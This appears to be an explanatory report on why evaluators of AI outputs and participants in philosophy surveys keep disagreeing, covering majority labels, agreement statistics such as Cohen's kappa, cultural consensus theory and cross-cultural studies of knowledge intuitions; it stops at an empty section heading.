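# Persistent minority disagreement among evaluators about acceptable outputs

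## Evaluators, verdicts and the method of cases

People who build and study artificial intelligence systems often need to know whether an output is acceptable, for example whether a chatbot's answer to a medical question meets a clinical standard or whether a reply to someone in distress might do harm. No instrument measures this directly, so researchers ask people to judge and usually record the majority answer as correct. A minority often disagrees. Some of this disagreement comes from haste or misread instructions and disappears when people look again, but some persists. This raises the question of what researchers may conclude about an output that a minority of careful judges still rejects. Philosophers have debated a similar question for more than two decades, because they too draw conclusions from judgements about described situations, and surveys have shown that people disagree about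 some of them.

A conversation in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) illustrates how such a division can arise. A user writes to Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, as a father three months after the loss of his baby son. The model replies that his grief is real and needs no apology, then asks how he and his partner are doing with each other. He answers that the question made him feel he was "supposed to make it about us", when he had only wanted someone to say that he had lost the child too. Two evaluators could both read this exchange correctly and still disagree about the first reply. One could pass it because it is warm and does nothing to endanger him. Another could fail it because he wanted recognition of his own loss and got a question about his partner.

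Trained specialists disagree similarly. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 model replies to invented mental-health messages. The psychiatrists first practised using the rating scales together for 90 minutes, and they did not know which model wrote each reply. Across eight factors, each rated on a five-point scale, the intraclass correlation (roughly, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies) ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Researchers conventionally want at least 0.40. Agreement was lowest on "boundaries", meaning how clearly a reply states the limits of a language model and refers the user to professional help. Psychiatrist A gave 170 replies a 4 on this factor, and psychiatrist C gave 163 of the same replies a 2. In interviews, C explained that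 a high rating required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

The figure of 163 out of 170 is a little less striking than it looks, since C gave a 2 to 332 of all 360 replies. It reflects C's standard more than those particular texts. It is interesting here because two careful people read the same replies and applied different standards.

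Careful evaluators do not always disagree, even on sensitive material. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), raters used criteria that the researchers had developed with clinical psychologists and psychiatrists, and they reached substantial agreement on replies to users who showed symptoms of psychosis. The raters were apparently not specialists, since the paper lists using domain experts as future work.

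### Items, evaluators and verdicts

An *item* is one thing to be judged, such as a model's answer to a prompt or, in philosophy, a described case. An *evaluator*, or rater, is a person or model that judges items. A *verdict* is one evaluator's judgment of one item, usually "acceptable" or "not acceptable" in this report. Many studies collect ratings on a scale instead, so someone has to choose a cut-off to turn them into verdicts. With a cut-off of 3 on the boundaries scale, psychiatrist A's 4 counts as an acceptance and psychiatrist C's 2 as a rejection, but with a cut-off of 2, both count as acceptances.

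The *evaluator population* is the group a sample of evaluators is meant to represent, though the sample may represent it poorly. In *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026), psychiatrists licensed by the American Board of Psychiatry and Neurology rated model answers. The researchers recruited them through email flyers to academic psychiatry departments, so psychiatrists without a university connection had little chance to take part. If the intended population is every psychiatrist with that licence, the share who would dissent could be smaller or larger than a fifth even if a fifth of the sample dissented.

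*Persistent minority disagreement* is a dissenting share of verdicts that remains when evaluators carefully repeat the judgement and when more evaluators join them. A *contested item* is an item with such disagreement. Studies often have evidence for only one of these two conditions. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, each psychiatrist rated each reply once, so nobody knows how often psychiatrist C would have given the same reply the same score a month later. The evidence for persistence in that study comes from the joint practice session, the consistent direction of the differences and the interviews.

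The panel was also small. If three evaluators are a random sample and one dissents, the exact 95% confidence interval for the dissenting share of the population runs from about 1% to about 90%. Researchers have used larger panels for simpler tasks. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) reports that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had 50 annotators judge how far one sentence follows from another, and that the annotators' disagreements were reproducible.

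"Acceptable" differs from "correct", which often stands in for it. A correct output matches the facts or the best evidence. The rubric (the written scoring guide) of Jafari and colleagues defines correctness as conformity with clinical evidence and has a separate scale for empathy. The grading instructions in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) place "blunt" replies at the lowest level of empathy and include a warning not to confuse empathy with correctness. A blunt reply to a grieving user can therefore have every fact right and still get the lowest mark for empathy. To decide whether the reply is acceptable, an evaluator must also judge how much of each quality this user needed.

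A *preferred* output is one that somebody chose over another. Developers train some systems on such choices, but train safety classifiers on labels of "safe" and "unsafe". A choice between two replies always produces a winner, even when both are bad. One questionnaire item in *The Pursuit of Empathy* (2025) presents several model replies to a bereaved speaker who feels angry "at her for leaving me alone". One reply suggests a grief support group; another talks about narcissistic parents and recommends raising the matter with the parent. Almost anyone would prefer the first, but it opens with "adult children dealing with grief is really tough", and an evaluator could reasonably think neither fit to send.

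### How verdicts become labels, and labels a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a rule for scoring performance on them. When items require judgement, the benchmark's builders collect verdicts from evaluators and reduce those for each item to one recorded answer, the label. The most common choice is the *majority label*, the verdict that most evaluators gave. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians judged whether a model's response met each criterion, and their majority vote became the reference label for testing an automated grader. A three-to-none vote and a two-to-one vote produce the same label, so the label does not show whether anyone dissented.

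The labels are then used to score graders. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items and its three evaluators split two to one on 30 of them. A grader that always matches the majority scores 100, while one that matches the dissenter on every contested item scores 70, the same score as a grader that made 30 plain mistakes.

Verdicts on single criteria can also be combined into a score for the whole output. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above search results, on medical questions. GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, judged each summary against its own list of criteria, 41,180 across all the summaries. Each score compared the points earned with the points available, so it depended on how the grader decided whether a criterion was met. To check the grader, the researchers used physicians' verdicts from HealthBench, a medical benchmark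 from OpenAI, and compared the grader's answer with each physician's verdict separately instead of taking a majority. This method counts dissenting verdicts, but it also means that no grader can get a perfect score when two physicians differ, because any answer matches one of them and contradicts the other.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases and that the median case had only two graders. When two graders disagree, there is no majority, so a benchmark that needs a single label must get it another way, such as by having another physician decide.

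### Observed agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is *observed agreement*, the share of items on which two evaluators give the same verdict. It flatters evaluators who say the same thing nearly all the time. Two people who each accept 95% of replies without reading them will agree on about 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

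kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. Suppose evaluators A and B judge 100 replies as follows.

| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 70 | 10 |
| A rejects | 10 | 10 |

Suppose two evaluators give the same verdict on 80 of 100 replies, so observed agreement is 0.80, and each accepts 80% of the replies. If their verdicts were independent, both would accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the replies and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. If the 80 agreements had been 40 joint acceptances and 40 joint rejections, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.60, with the same number of disputed replies.

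Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort HealthBench's criteria into factual, procedural and normative ones. Observed agreement was 0.80 and chance agreement was 0.65, which gives about 0.43 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance that can be used with more than two evaluators.

Medical benchmarks often report macro-F1 instead, which treats one party's verdicts as the target and the other's as predictions. Each of the two possible verdicts gets a score, calculated as twice the number of matches on that verdict divided by that same number plus the number of mismatches. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. In the table above, acceptance scores 140/160 = 0.875 and rejection scores 20/40 = 0.50, so macro-F1 is about 0.69. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, prefers macro-F1 to raw agreement because it counts the rarer verdict as much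 as the common one. The same 100 pairs of verdicts yield 0.80, 0.69 or 0.375, depending on the measure.

These numbers don't show why the evaluators disagreed. A and B may have disagreed on the 20 replies because they share one standard and each made ten mistakes. The instructions may not have said whether to judge the last reply or the whole conversation, and A and B may have interpreted them differently. Or A may tolerate blunt replies with sound advice while B tolerates warm replies with thin advice. All three explanations can produce the same four counts, and kappa depends only on those counts. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) sorts the possible reasons into differences between raters, problems in the texts, unclear tasks and randomness, all of which are compatible with a low kappa.

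Only other evidence, such as repeated judgements or the evaluators' own reasons, can show how much disagreement comes from ambiguity and how much from error. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), a study of how people interpret the link between two pieces of text, reports a manual review of 300 annotations that attributed 31% to inherent ambiguity and 11% to annotation error. High agreement needs the same caution. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) describes an item on which 82 of 100 annotators took "technological advancement" to imply advancement in electronics, although other kinds of technology exist.

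### Intuitions and the method of cases

Experimental philosophy has studied divided verdicts on cases more persistently than any other field. *Experimental Philosophy* (Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen 2026) describes it as the use of empirical methods for philosophical purposes. The field's best-known tool is a questionnaire in which participants read a short story, called a vignette, and answer a question about it. Experimental philosophers also analyse collections of texts and observe behaviour. Many of the vignettes come from philosophers' thought experiments, and the answers are meant to capture *intuitions*.

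An intuition here means a person's immediate judgement about a case, made without a worked-out argument. Philosophers disagree about what intuitions are, and in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, Horvath (2022) offers only a rough marker: the person cannot fully trace the judgement to conscious reasoning, perception or memory, and it seems to come by itself. An evaluator who feels at once that the question about the father's partner was out of place has an intuition in this sense, but one who reaches the same verdict by working down a rubric does not.

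The *method of cases* uses such judgements to test general philosophical claims. A philosopher describes a situation in which a claim implies a particular verdict and asks whether that verdict seems right. If it does not, the case counts against the claim.

The standard example concerns knowledge. On a traditional account, to know something is to believe it, to be right, and to have good grounds for the belief. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), the American philosopher Edmund Gettier described a case in which the president of a company tells a man called Smith that another man, Jones, will get a certain job. Smith has also counted ten coins in Jones's pocket, so he concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Smith does not know that he himself will get the job and that he too has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has good grounds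 for it, but he is right only by luck. Gettier thought it clear that Smith's belief is not knowledge, and most philosophers have taken the case as a refutation of the traditional account.

In the vocabulary above, Smith's story is an item and Gettier is one evaluator with one verdict. A philosopher who uses that verdict to draw a conclusion about the ordinary concept of knowledge has to assume that other people would judge the case the same way. Sytsma and colleagues call this the generalization assumption. A benchmark builder makes a similar assumption when treating three physicians as representative of their profession. Experimental philosophers began testing the generalization assumption with surveys in the early 2000s, and on some cases they found differences between groups or a lasting split within one.

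There are two main readings of such findings. On the *analytic reading*, also called the proper foundation view, survey verdicts are evidence about a concept that the respondents share, and careful surveys give the method of cases a better basis than one philosopher's intuition. On the *restrictionist reading*, variation in the verdicts is a reason to restrict the use of such verdicts as evidence.

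## What a lasting minority can consist of

Both readings start from the fact that a minority keeps dissenting, but how much we can conclude from that depends on the cause of the dissent. If 30 of 100 evaluators reject a reply, and repeating the exercise a month later again produces roughly 30 rejections, there are at least five possible explanations, each requiring a different check.

The least interesting possibility is careless error. Such errors tend to disappear on a second look, so researchers can show evaluators their own verdicts and ask whether they stand by them. They can also include items with an obvious answer. Someone who dissents on 30% of items through inattention should get many of the obvious ones wrong too. If the dissenters rarely do, inattention can't explain a minority of that size.

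Evaluators may also understand an unclear task in different ways. One can test for this by asking them what they took the question to mean, rewording it, and seeing whether they still disagree. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, studied tweets that five annotators had searched for enthymemes, arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. Some tweets refer to outside material that an annotator could look up to settle what the author meant. Others contain an ironic remark or a rhetorical question, and looking things up cannot settle whether the author is implying a premise at all. More context should reduce disagreement about the outside references but not about the irony.

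Even when evaluators are careful and agree on what the question asks, dissent can come from conflict within each person or from stable differences between individuals or groups. A person in conflict feels some pull towards both verdicts, which researchers can detect by offering "both" as an answer or by having people rate the two sides separately. To look for stable differences between individuals, researchers ask the same people again, ideally after they have forgotten their first answer, and check whether the same people dissent. To look for differences between groups, they choose the groups beforehand and compare the share of dissenters in each.

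### Seventy acceptances out of a hundred

One round of verdicts is not enough to distinguish these last possibilities. Suppose that 100 evaluators judge an item, 80 from group A and 20 from group B, and 70 of them accept it. In case 1, each evaluator would accept the item 70% of the time. In case 2, the same 70 people always accept it, 56 of the 80 in group A and 14 of the 20 in group B. In case 3, 68 of the 80 in group A always accept it, but only 2 of the 20 in group B do.

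| | Acceptances in group A | Acceptances in group B | Chance that a person's two verdicts match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: everyone wavers | about 56 of 80 | about 14 of 20 | 58% |
| Case 2: individuals differ | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 100% |
| Case 3: groups differ | 68 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 100% |

The 58% figure is correct if a person's two verdicts are independent. The chance of accepting twice is then 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the chance of rejecting twice is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In a second round of case 1, about 21 of the 70 people who accepted would switch to rejecting, and about 21 of the 30 who rejected would switch to accepting. The number accepting would stay near 70 even though about 42 people had changed their verdicts. A minority can therefore stay about the same size while its members change.

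Distinguishing case 2 from case 3 requires comparing the groups' acceptance rates, which are 70% in both groups in case 2 but 85% and 10% in case 3. Repeating the evaluation doesn't help, because no evaluator changes their judgment in either case.

Real evaluators will rarely fit one case exactly. If 79% of them gave the same verdict in both rounds, half might waver as in case 1 while the other half never change. Or everyone might lean strongly to one side, with about three quarters accepting 88% of the time and the rest 12%. Both populations produce about 70 acceptances and the same match rate. Collecting four verdicts from each person would begin to show the difference, because about 13% of the first population would split two to two, against 7% of the second. Evaluators who remember their first answer will also tend to repeat it, so wavering people can look settled if the second round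 comes too soon.

The group comparison also works only for groups that somebody thought to record. In case 3, if groups A and B have the same mix of ages, researchers who compare age groups will find 70% in each and mistake it for case 2. In *Conflicting Intuitions*, Knobe (2026) credits the philosopher Jonathan Weinberg with a similar objection to Knobe's own earlier work, in which he had called intuitions stable because answers hardly varied between groups. Weinberg pointed out that something must make people answer in opposite ways, so a lack of variation by country shows only that country is not what matters. Knobe accepts the objection and now thinks the deeper question is what happens inside each person.

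### Conflict within one person

Knobe argues that ordinary people split over traditional philosophical questions mainly because individuals have intuitions on both sides. In his running example, a town that suffers from loud parties forbids people to make music at home after midnight if they live within 50 feet of a neighbour. A woman comes back to her apartment late one night and sings to herself, almost inaudibly. Her singing goes against the wording of the rule but not its purpose. Knobe reports feeling both that she had violated the rule and that she had not, and he thinks most people react like this, even though a questionnaire makes them pick one answer.

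Part of Knobe's case comes from existing theories of why answers split, which usually involve two psychological processes that favour opposite answers. In one dilemma, for example, someone could save several lives by pushing a person off a footbridge. According to one theory, people estimate the consequences of pushing, which look good on balance, and also attach a negative value to the act itself, whatever its consequences. On this theory everyone has both processes, so if both run to completion, the same person should end up with both intuitions. A theorist could avoid this by supposing that whichever process finishes first shuts down the other, but Knobe considers that ad hoc, since people supposedly have both processes because they need both to act well.

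He then turns to studies whose data bear on the question, though none was designed to test his hypothesis. Brian Flanagan and colleagues (2023) gave each participant four cases of possible rule-breaking. In two of them a person broke the wording of a rule but not its purpose, as the singer did, and in the other two a person kept to the wording but defeated the purpose. Anyone who always went by the wording would find a violation only in the singer-type cases, and anyone who always went by the purpose would find one only in the other two. Knobe reanalysed the data and found that the great majority of participants followed the wording in some cases and the purpose in others, with a general lean towards the wording.

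This is good evidence that people do not fall into two fixed camps, but weaker evidence that anybody felt drawn to both the wording and the purpose in the same case. Knobe mentions a rival explanation, in which a person has only one intuition about each case, based on the wording with a probability of, say, 0.65 and otherwise on the purpose. If the four cases were independent, 0.65⁴, or about 18% of people, would follow the wording throughout and about 1.5% would follow the purpose throughout. The remaining 80% would mix their answers without ever feeling torn. Knobe says he knows of no research that spells out this alternative and tests it.

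Studies that let people endorse both sides come closer to what Knobe needs. Oisín Deery and colleagues had participants rate separate statements about compatibilism, the view that people can act freely even if earlier events fully determine everything they do, and its denial, incompatibilism. Four statements expressed a form of compatibilism, for example that deciding on the basis of my own values is enough to make me the ultimate source of my decisions. Four expressed the opposite, for example that this is not enough unless I also had the final say about what my values were. Knobe averaged each person's ratings for the two sets and found that most participants agreed with both. Those who agreed more with one set also tended to agree more with the other. A habit of agreeing with any statement in a questionnaire could partly explain both results.

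The clearest results concern the Ship of Theseus, an old puzzle about identity. An owner replaces the planks of a boat one by one over many years, keeps the old planks, and finally builds a second boat from them. Which is the original boat? David Rose and colleagues (2020) gave a version of this puzzle to 25 samples of people in 22 countries, who had to choose one boat. In 13 of the samples, between 60% and 70% chose the repaired boat. People were mostly confident whichever boat they picked, and Rose and colleagues took such large, confident minorities as a sign that people are ambivalent about the case. Campdelacreu and colleagues (2020) objected that this showed disagreement between people, not indecision within any of them. The objection seems right, since a population like the one in case 2 would give the same result.

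Vilius Dranseika (2024) therefore added two options, "both" and "neither". In the experiment that Knobe presents, most participants chose "both", agreeing that it makes sense to call either ship the original. Dranseika ran five such studies, each with roughly 100 to 135 British and American participants, and "both" was the most frequent answer in all of them, at 44% to 71%. He then asked everyone to name the better candidate. Of those who had answered "both", 71% picked the ship of old parts in one study, but only 27% did so in two others that used a longer story. A forced choice can thus produce a majority for either side among people who are similarly ambivalent.

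An answer of "both" does not always mean conflict, though. Some participants comfortably explained that one boat has the original material and the other has the history, so they saw two senses of "the same boat" and no need to choose between them. The rule about music may work similarly. Knobe cites a study in which participants tended to agree that someone like the singer violated the rule in a narrow sense, but also that she did not truly violate it, given what violating it really means. For an evaluator in this position, "acceptable" may have two senses, and the remedy is to ask about each separately.

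Evaluators can also feel conflicted and still answer consistently. On Knobe's account, one process produces the intuitions and a separate process picks an answer when they clash. Suppose all 100 evaluators feel torn about a reply that breaks the wording of a guideline but serves its purpose, and 70 have a settled habit of going by the purpose while 30 go by the wording. Each would give the same verdict every time, so their match rate would be 100%, as in case 2, even though they all have both intuitions. Verdicts that change therefore show that evaluators waver, but evaluators whose verdicts stay the same may still feel conflicted.

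Some experimental evidence supports a separate step of this kind. Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues (2022) told participants that another person had received the same rule-breaking case and that they could earn money by matching that person's answer. Participants' answers moved towards the wording of the rule. The researchers had expected this because they think people want to read the law as others do and treat the wording as the obvious reading to agree on. This would explain the lean towards the wording in Flanagan's data without assuming that anyone fails to see the rule's purpose. Differences between groups could arise in the same way. Men are more likely than women to favour sacrificing one person to save several, and Knobe interprets this to mean that both feel the same conflict but tend to resolve it differently.

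Knobe calls the evidence for his hypothesis moderate, somewhat limited and unsystematic. He confines the claim to questions on which philosophers have long disagreed, leaving out those on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether it is wrong to torture innocent children. Nobody knows whether judging a chatbot's reply to a grieving father is like answering one of the long-disputed questions. Knobe also thinks it almost certain that people sometimes have different intuitions, particularly when one of the intuitions requires knowledge that not everybody has. In a study by John Protzko and colleagues (2023), participants considered a case in which two people's brains were swapped, and the less educated were more inclined to say that a person's obligations stay with the body. Knobe suggests that some of them may not have known enough about what the brain does to have the opposite intuition.

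### Stable differences between individuals

Other researchers have found much more consistent participants than Flanagan's. Adam Feltz, Edward Cokely and Thomas Nadelhoffer (2009) described a universe in which earlier events fully cause every action, and asked each participant about two men there, one who commits a violent crime and one who cheats on his taxes. 67% of participants denied that either man could be free and morally responsible, and only 8% gave different answers about the two. If everyone had wavered as in case 1, with the same overall shares, about four in ten would have given different answers.

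In an earlier experiment, Shaun Nichols and Knobe (2007) showed the two cases to separate groups, and 64% said the violent offender could be fully responsible, but only 23% said so of the tax cheat. If individuals reacted to the cases as those groups did, at least 41% would answer differently for the two cases. Only 8% of the people who saw both cases did so, perhaps because they noticed the similarity and tried to be consistent. Consistency within one questionnaire is therefore weaker evidence of a stable difference than consistency over several months.

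If individuals do differ stably, something about them should predict which side they take. Feltz and Cokely (2009) proposed extraversion, the tendency to be outgoing and sociable. Among 58 undergraduates, the more extraverted were more likely to give compatibilist answers. Mortensen and Nagel (2014), in *Armchair-friendly Experimental Philosophy*, considered that conclusion premature because it rested on one emotionally charged story. They noted that Nadelhoffer and colleagues had since tested over 800 people with a wider range of stories, and found that extraversion had a small but statistically significant correlation with answers to three questions and none with compatibilist answers in general. Mortensen and Nagel were also sceptical of reported differences by age and gender, most of which had disappeared when other researchers repeated the studies.

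The personality finding has fared better than they expected. *Extraversion and compatibilist intuitions* (Feltz, 2019) pooled 17 published and eight unpublished studies, with 2,811 participants in all, and found a correlation of about 0.19 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.24). The correlation was strongest, at 0.22, for stories about emotionally charged acts such as murder. For stories with little emotion, including plain questions about whether free will is compatible with determinism, it was 0.09, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.23, so there may be no link in those cases. This partly reconciles the two sides, since the original finding used a charged story and Nadelhoffer and colleagues found little once they varied the material. Feltz is one of the two people who first proposed the link. Including unpublished studies helps counter the tendency of journals to print only positive results,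 and his check for that bias fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

A correlation of 0.19 is small, with extraversion accounting for about 3.5% of the variation in answers. If half of all people were compatibilists, roughly 59% of the more extraverted half would be, against 41% of the less extraverted half. The correlation shows that the answers are not pure noise, and Feltz and Cokely have used it to argue against some uses of intuitions, but it is too weak to identify the dissenters on a panel. It also does not rule out Knobe's hypothesis, since extraverts may feel the same conflict as everyone else and settle it differently.

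Mortensen and Nagel cite work by the psychologist Asher Koriat and colleagues, who found that people are on average less confident in minority judgements, and that judgements made with low confidence change more often over time. This suggests that many dissenters are wavering and happened to choose the less popular answer. The confident minorities in the Ship of Theseus survey do not fit this pattern so well. Dranseika's results suggest that such averages combine two kinds of respondent. In his first study, people who had answered "both" reported a median confidence of 65% when they had to choose one boat, compared with 90% for those who had favoured one boat from the start.

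### Testing for a single answer key

Cultural consensus theory is a way to test whether one set of correct answers, shared by everybody, could account for all the disagreement on a panel. The anthropologists A. Kimball Romney and Susan Weller and the psychologist William Batchelder introduced it in *Culture as Consensus* (1986). They had in mind an anthropologist who questions members of a community about, for example, which illnesses are contagious, without knowing the community's answers in advance.

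The model makes three assumptions. There is one answer key for the whole group. Given that key, people answer independently of one another. And each person has a fixed competence, D, which is the probability of knowing the answer to any question on the list. Someone who does not know guesses, and on a yes/no question the guess is right half the time, so the probability of a correct answer is D + (1 − D)/2. Two people match when both are right or both are wrong, and a little algebra gives their expected match rate:

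match rate = (1 + D₁ × D₂) / 2

Twice the match rate, minus 1, therefore equals the product of the two competences. This is useful because researchers can count matches without knowing the key. Suppose evaluators X and Y match on 74% of items, X and Z on 70%, and Y and Z on 65%. The three products are then 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. Multiplying the two that involve X and dividing by the third gives X's competence squared: 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64. X's competence is therefore 0.8, and the same method gives 0.6 for Y and 0.5 for Z. The researchers can then give X's answers more weight than Z's when they estimate the key.

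With more people there are more match rates than competences, so the model can fail to fit. Researchers test the fit with a factor analysis, which looks for the smallest number of underlying patterns that reproduce the table of match rates. By convention they accept a single answer key if the largest factor is at least three times the size of the next and nobody has a negative competence. If a panel contained two camps with opposite standards, people from different camps would match less than half the time. The product of their competences would then have to be negative, which is impossible if both are positive.

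A small minority with a slightly different standard is much harder to spot. Suppose a panel of perfectly consistent evaluators judges 100 items. Most follow one standard, while two dissenters follow another that gives a different verdict on 10 items. Each dissenter matches every member of the majority on 90 items, so the model assigns each dissenter a competence of 0.8, as though they knew 80 answers and guessed the other 20. Two evaluators with that competence should match each other on 82 items, but the dissenters match on all 100, which reveals their shared standard. With only one dissenter, this comparison would be impossible, and the model would treat a principled standard as ignorance.

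The model cannot represent inner conflict either. If everyone accepts an item on 70% of occasions, as in case 1, the model has to describe them as people with a competence of 0.4 who are trying to recall that the item is acceptable. Its assumption that unsure people guess evenly is also doubtful for verdicts on acceptability, because a strict evaluator who is unsure will tend to reject. Psychiatrist C, who gave nearly every reply the same low boundaries score, is unlikely to have been guessing at random. Later versions of the theory allow for such leanings, but all of them need answers to many items from the same people, so they cannot explain a 70 to 30 split on a single reply.

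### Votes that are unusual for the person who cast them

Pastor and Oostdijk examine each annotator's voting record on 1,482 tweets about vaccination and immigration. Five annotators voted on whether each tweet contained an enthymeme, and they disagreed on 37% of the tweets. When the other four were unanimous, annotator A3 voted against them 16.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for A4.

Pastor and Oostdijk measure this using a profile of each annotator. The profile records how often the person votes each way when the other four are unanimous, split three to one, or evenly divided, excluding the tweet under examination. The deviation of a vote is 1 minus the probability of that vote under the annotator's own profile. At the average rates above, a lone dissent by A4 has a deviation of about 0.99, and one by A3 has a deviation of about 0.84.

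Pastor and Oostdijk then compare the deviations with the errors of a model that estimates, for each tweet, the probability that a reader will see an enthymeme. If the model gives a tweet 0.8, a "yes" vote has a surprise of 0.2 and a "no" vote a surprise of 0.8. The final score is the rank correlation between surprise and deviation across all votes. A high score would mean that the model errs mainly on votes that were unusual for the annotator who cast them, which they consider the most likely to be inconsistent annotation. A model that learned only from majority labels scored 0.112. Their best model, which learned to predict how the five votes would divide, scored 0.239, which is still a weak correlation.

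A3 dissented at nearly the same rate whether the other four annotators were unanimous (16.5%) or split three to one (16.3%), and Pastor and Oostdijk infer that A3 applied a stable personal standard. The flat rate alone would not justify that inference, because someone who answered at random on a third of the tweets and went along with the majority on the rest would also dissent about 17% of the time in both situations. But A3 also leaned further in one direction than anyone else, voting for an enthymeme on 64% of the tweets that divided the others evenly, while the corresponding figures for the other annotators ranged from 44% to 56%. This lean favours a stable standard, since random answers would have stayed near half.

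Pastor and Oostdijk warn that an unusual vote is not necessarily a mistake, and that regular dissent is only a rough sign of a settled perspective. When A4 disagrees with four colleagues on a rare occasion, A4 may have misread the tweet or noticed an implied premise that the other four missed. The vote is the same in both cases, so somebody would have to ask A4 which it was.

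## How far judgements differ between populations

Some dissenting minorities are distinct populations. If most members of one group accept a reply and most of another reject it, the size of the minority on a mixed panel depends on how many people the researchers recruited from each group. Experimental philosophers have looked for such differences since 2001. Other researchers failed to replicate their best-known result, but a related one has held up better. Experimental philosophers still disagree about the overall pattern.

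### The experiments of 2001

In *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001) asked whether judgements about knowledge depend on culture or social class. Two lines of research in psychology had led them to suspect that they do. Richard Nisbett and colleagues had reported that East Asians pay more attention to context and relationships, while Westerners focus on single objects and the rules that apply to them. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues had asked richer and poorer people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities about private acts that were disgusting but harmed nobody. The poorer people tended to call such acts seriously wrong, while the richer people did not. The difference between classes was usually larger than the difference between Brazilians and Americans of the same class.

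The "cultures" compared in the 2001 experiments were groups made up mostly of undergraduates at Rutgers University in New Jersey. The researchers sorted participants into these groups with an ethnic identification questionnaire.

The most famous item was a version of Gettier's counterexample. Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years, so Bob thinks she drives an American car. He does not know that someone has stolen the Buick and that Jill now drives a Pontiac, which is also American. Participants had to say whether Bob "really knows" that Jill drives an American car or "only believes" it. Most philosophers would say he only believes it, and 49 of the 66 Western students agreed. But 13 of the 23 East Asian students and 14 of the 23 students of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi descent answered "really knows".

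Three other items, called Truetemp cases, concern a man who can tell the temperature without knowing that he can. In the first, a falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that his estimates of the temperature are always right. He is unaware of the change. One day he correctly believes that it is 71 degrees in his room, and the question is whether he knows it. In the second, the rock is replaced by well-meaning scientists sent by the elders of the man's community. In the third, a radioactive meteor gives the same ability to everyone on an island. Weinberg and colleagues expected East Asian students to be less willing than Western students to say that Charles knows the temperature, because nobody else shares his ability. They expected this gap to close when the community had approved the change or shared in it.

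The table shows how many students in each group answered "really knows". It includes two more items on which the South Asian students differed from the Western ones. In one, a man believes on good evidence that nicotine alone does not cause cancer, and tobacco companies could have faked the evidence but did not. In the other, a father at the zoo correctly identifies a zebra but could not have told it apart from a cleverly painted mule.

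| Item | Western students | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Buick | 17 of 66 (26%) | East Asian: 13 of 23 (57%) |
| Buick | 17 of 66 (26%) | South Asian: 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Truetemp, falling rock | 61 of 189 (32%) | East Asian: 3 of 25 (12%) |
| Truetemp, elders | 77 of 217 (35%) | East Asian: 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Truetemp, whole island | 2 of 10 (20%) | East Asian: 10 of 31 (32%) |
| Nicotine | 7 of 66 (11%) | South Asian: 7 of 23 (30%) |
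| Zebra | 19 of 62 (31%) | South Asian: 12 of 24 (50%) |

To compare social classes, the researchers approached adults near shops in downtown New Brunswick and offered them McDonald's gift certificates. Twelve of the 24 who had never attended college said that Jim knows about the nicotine, compared with 6 of the 35 who had attended. On a story about a zebra, the figures were 8 of 24 and 4 of 34.

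The groups agreed on a control item. In it, Dave sometimes gets a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads, and the feeling is right about half the time. Only 6 of 59 adults in the street sample, and 2 of 69 Western and East Asian students, said that Dave knew the result when he happened to be right. Weinberg and colleagues, whose paper started the debate, took this as a sign that ordinary thinking about knowledge may have a universal core.

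The statistical evidence was weaker than the paper reported. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the groups do not differ, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The paper uses Fisher's exact test, which should add the probability of the observed split to the probabilities of all other splits that are at least as unlikely. The p-values in its appendix match the probability of the observed split alone, so they are too small. Adding the rest raises the p-value for the Buick case from 0.006 to 0.010 for East Asian students and from 0.002 to 0.004 for South Asian students. For Charles and the rock, it rises from 0.020 to 0.038. These results remain significant, but two differences on the zebra case do not. The p-value for Western and South Asian students rises from just under 0.050 to 0.13, and the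 p-value for social classes rises from 0.038 to 0.057.

The three Truetemp versions are also hard to compare. The East Asian share rose from 12% to 25% to 32%, as the researchers had predicted, but the samples were so small that even the difference between the first and last figures could easily be chance (p = 0.11). Only ten Western students answered the island version, and two of them answered "really knows", so the exact 95% confidence interval for the Western share runs from about 3% to 56%.

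### A different majority or a larger minority

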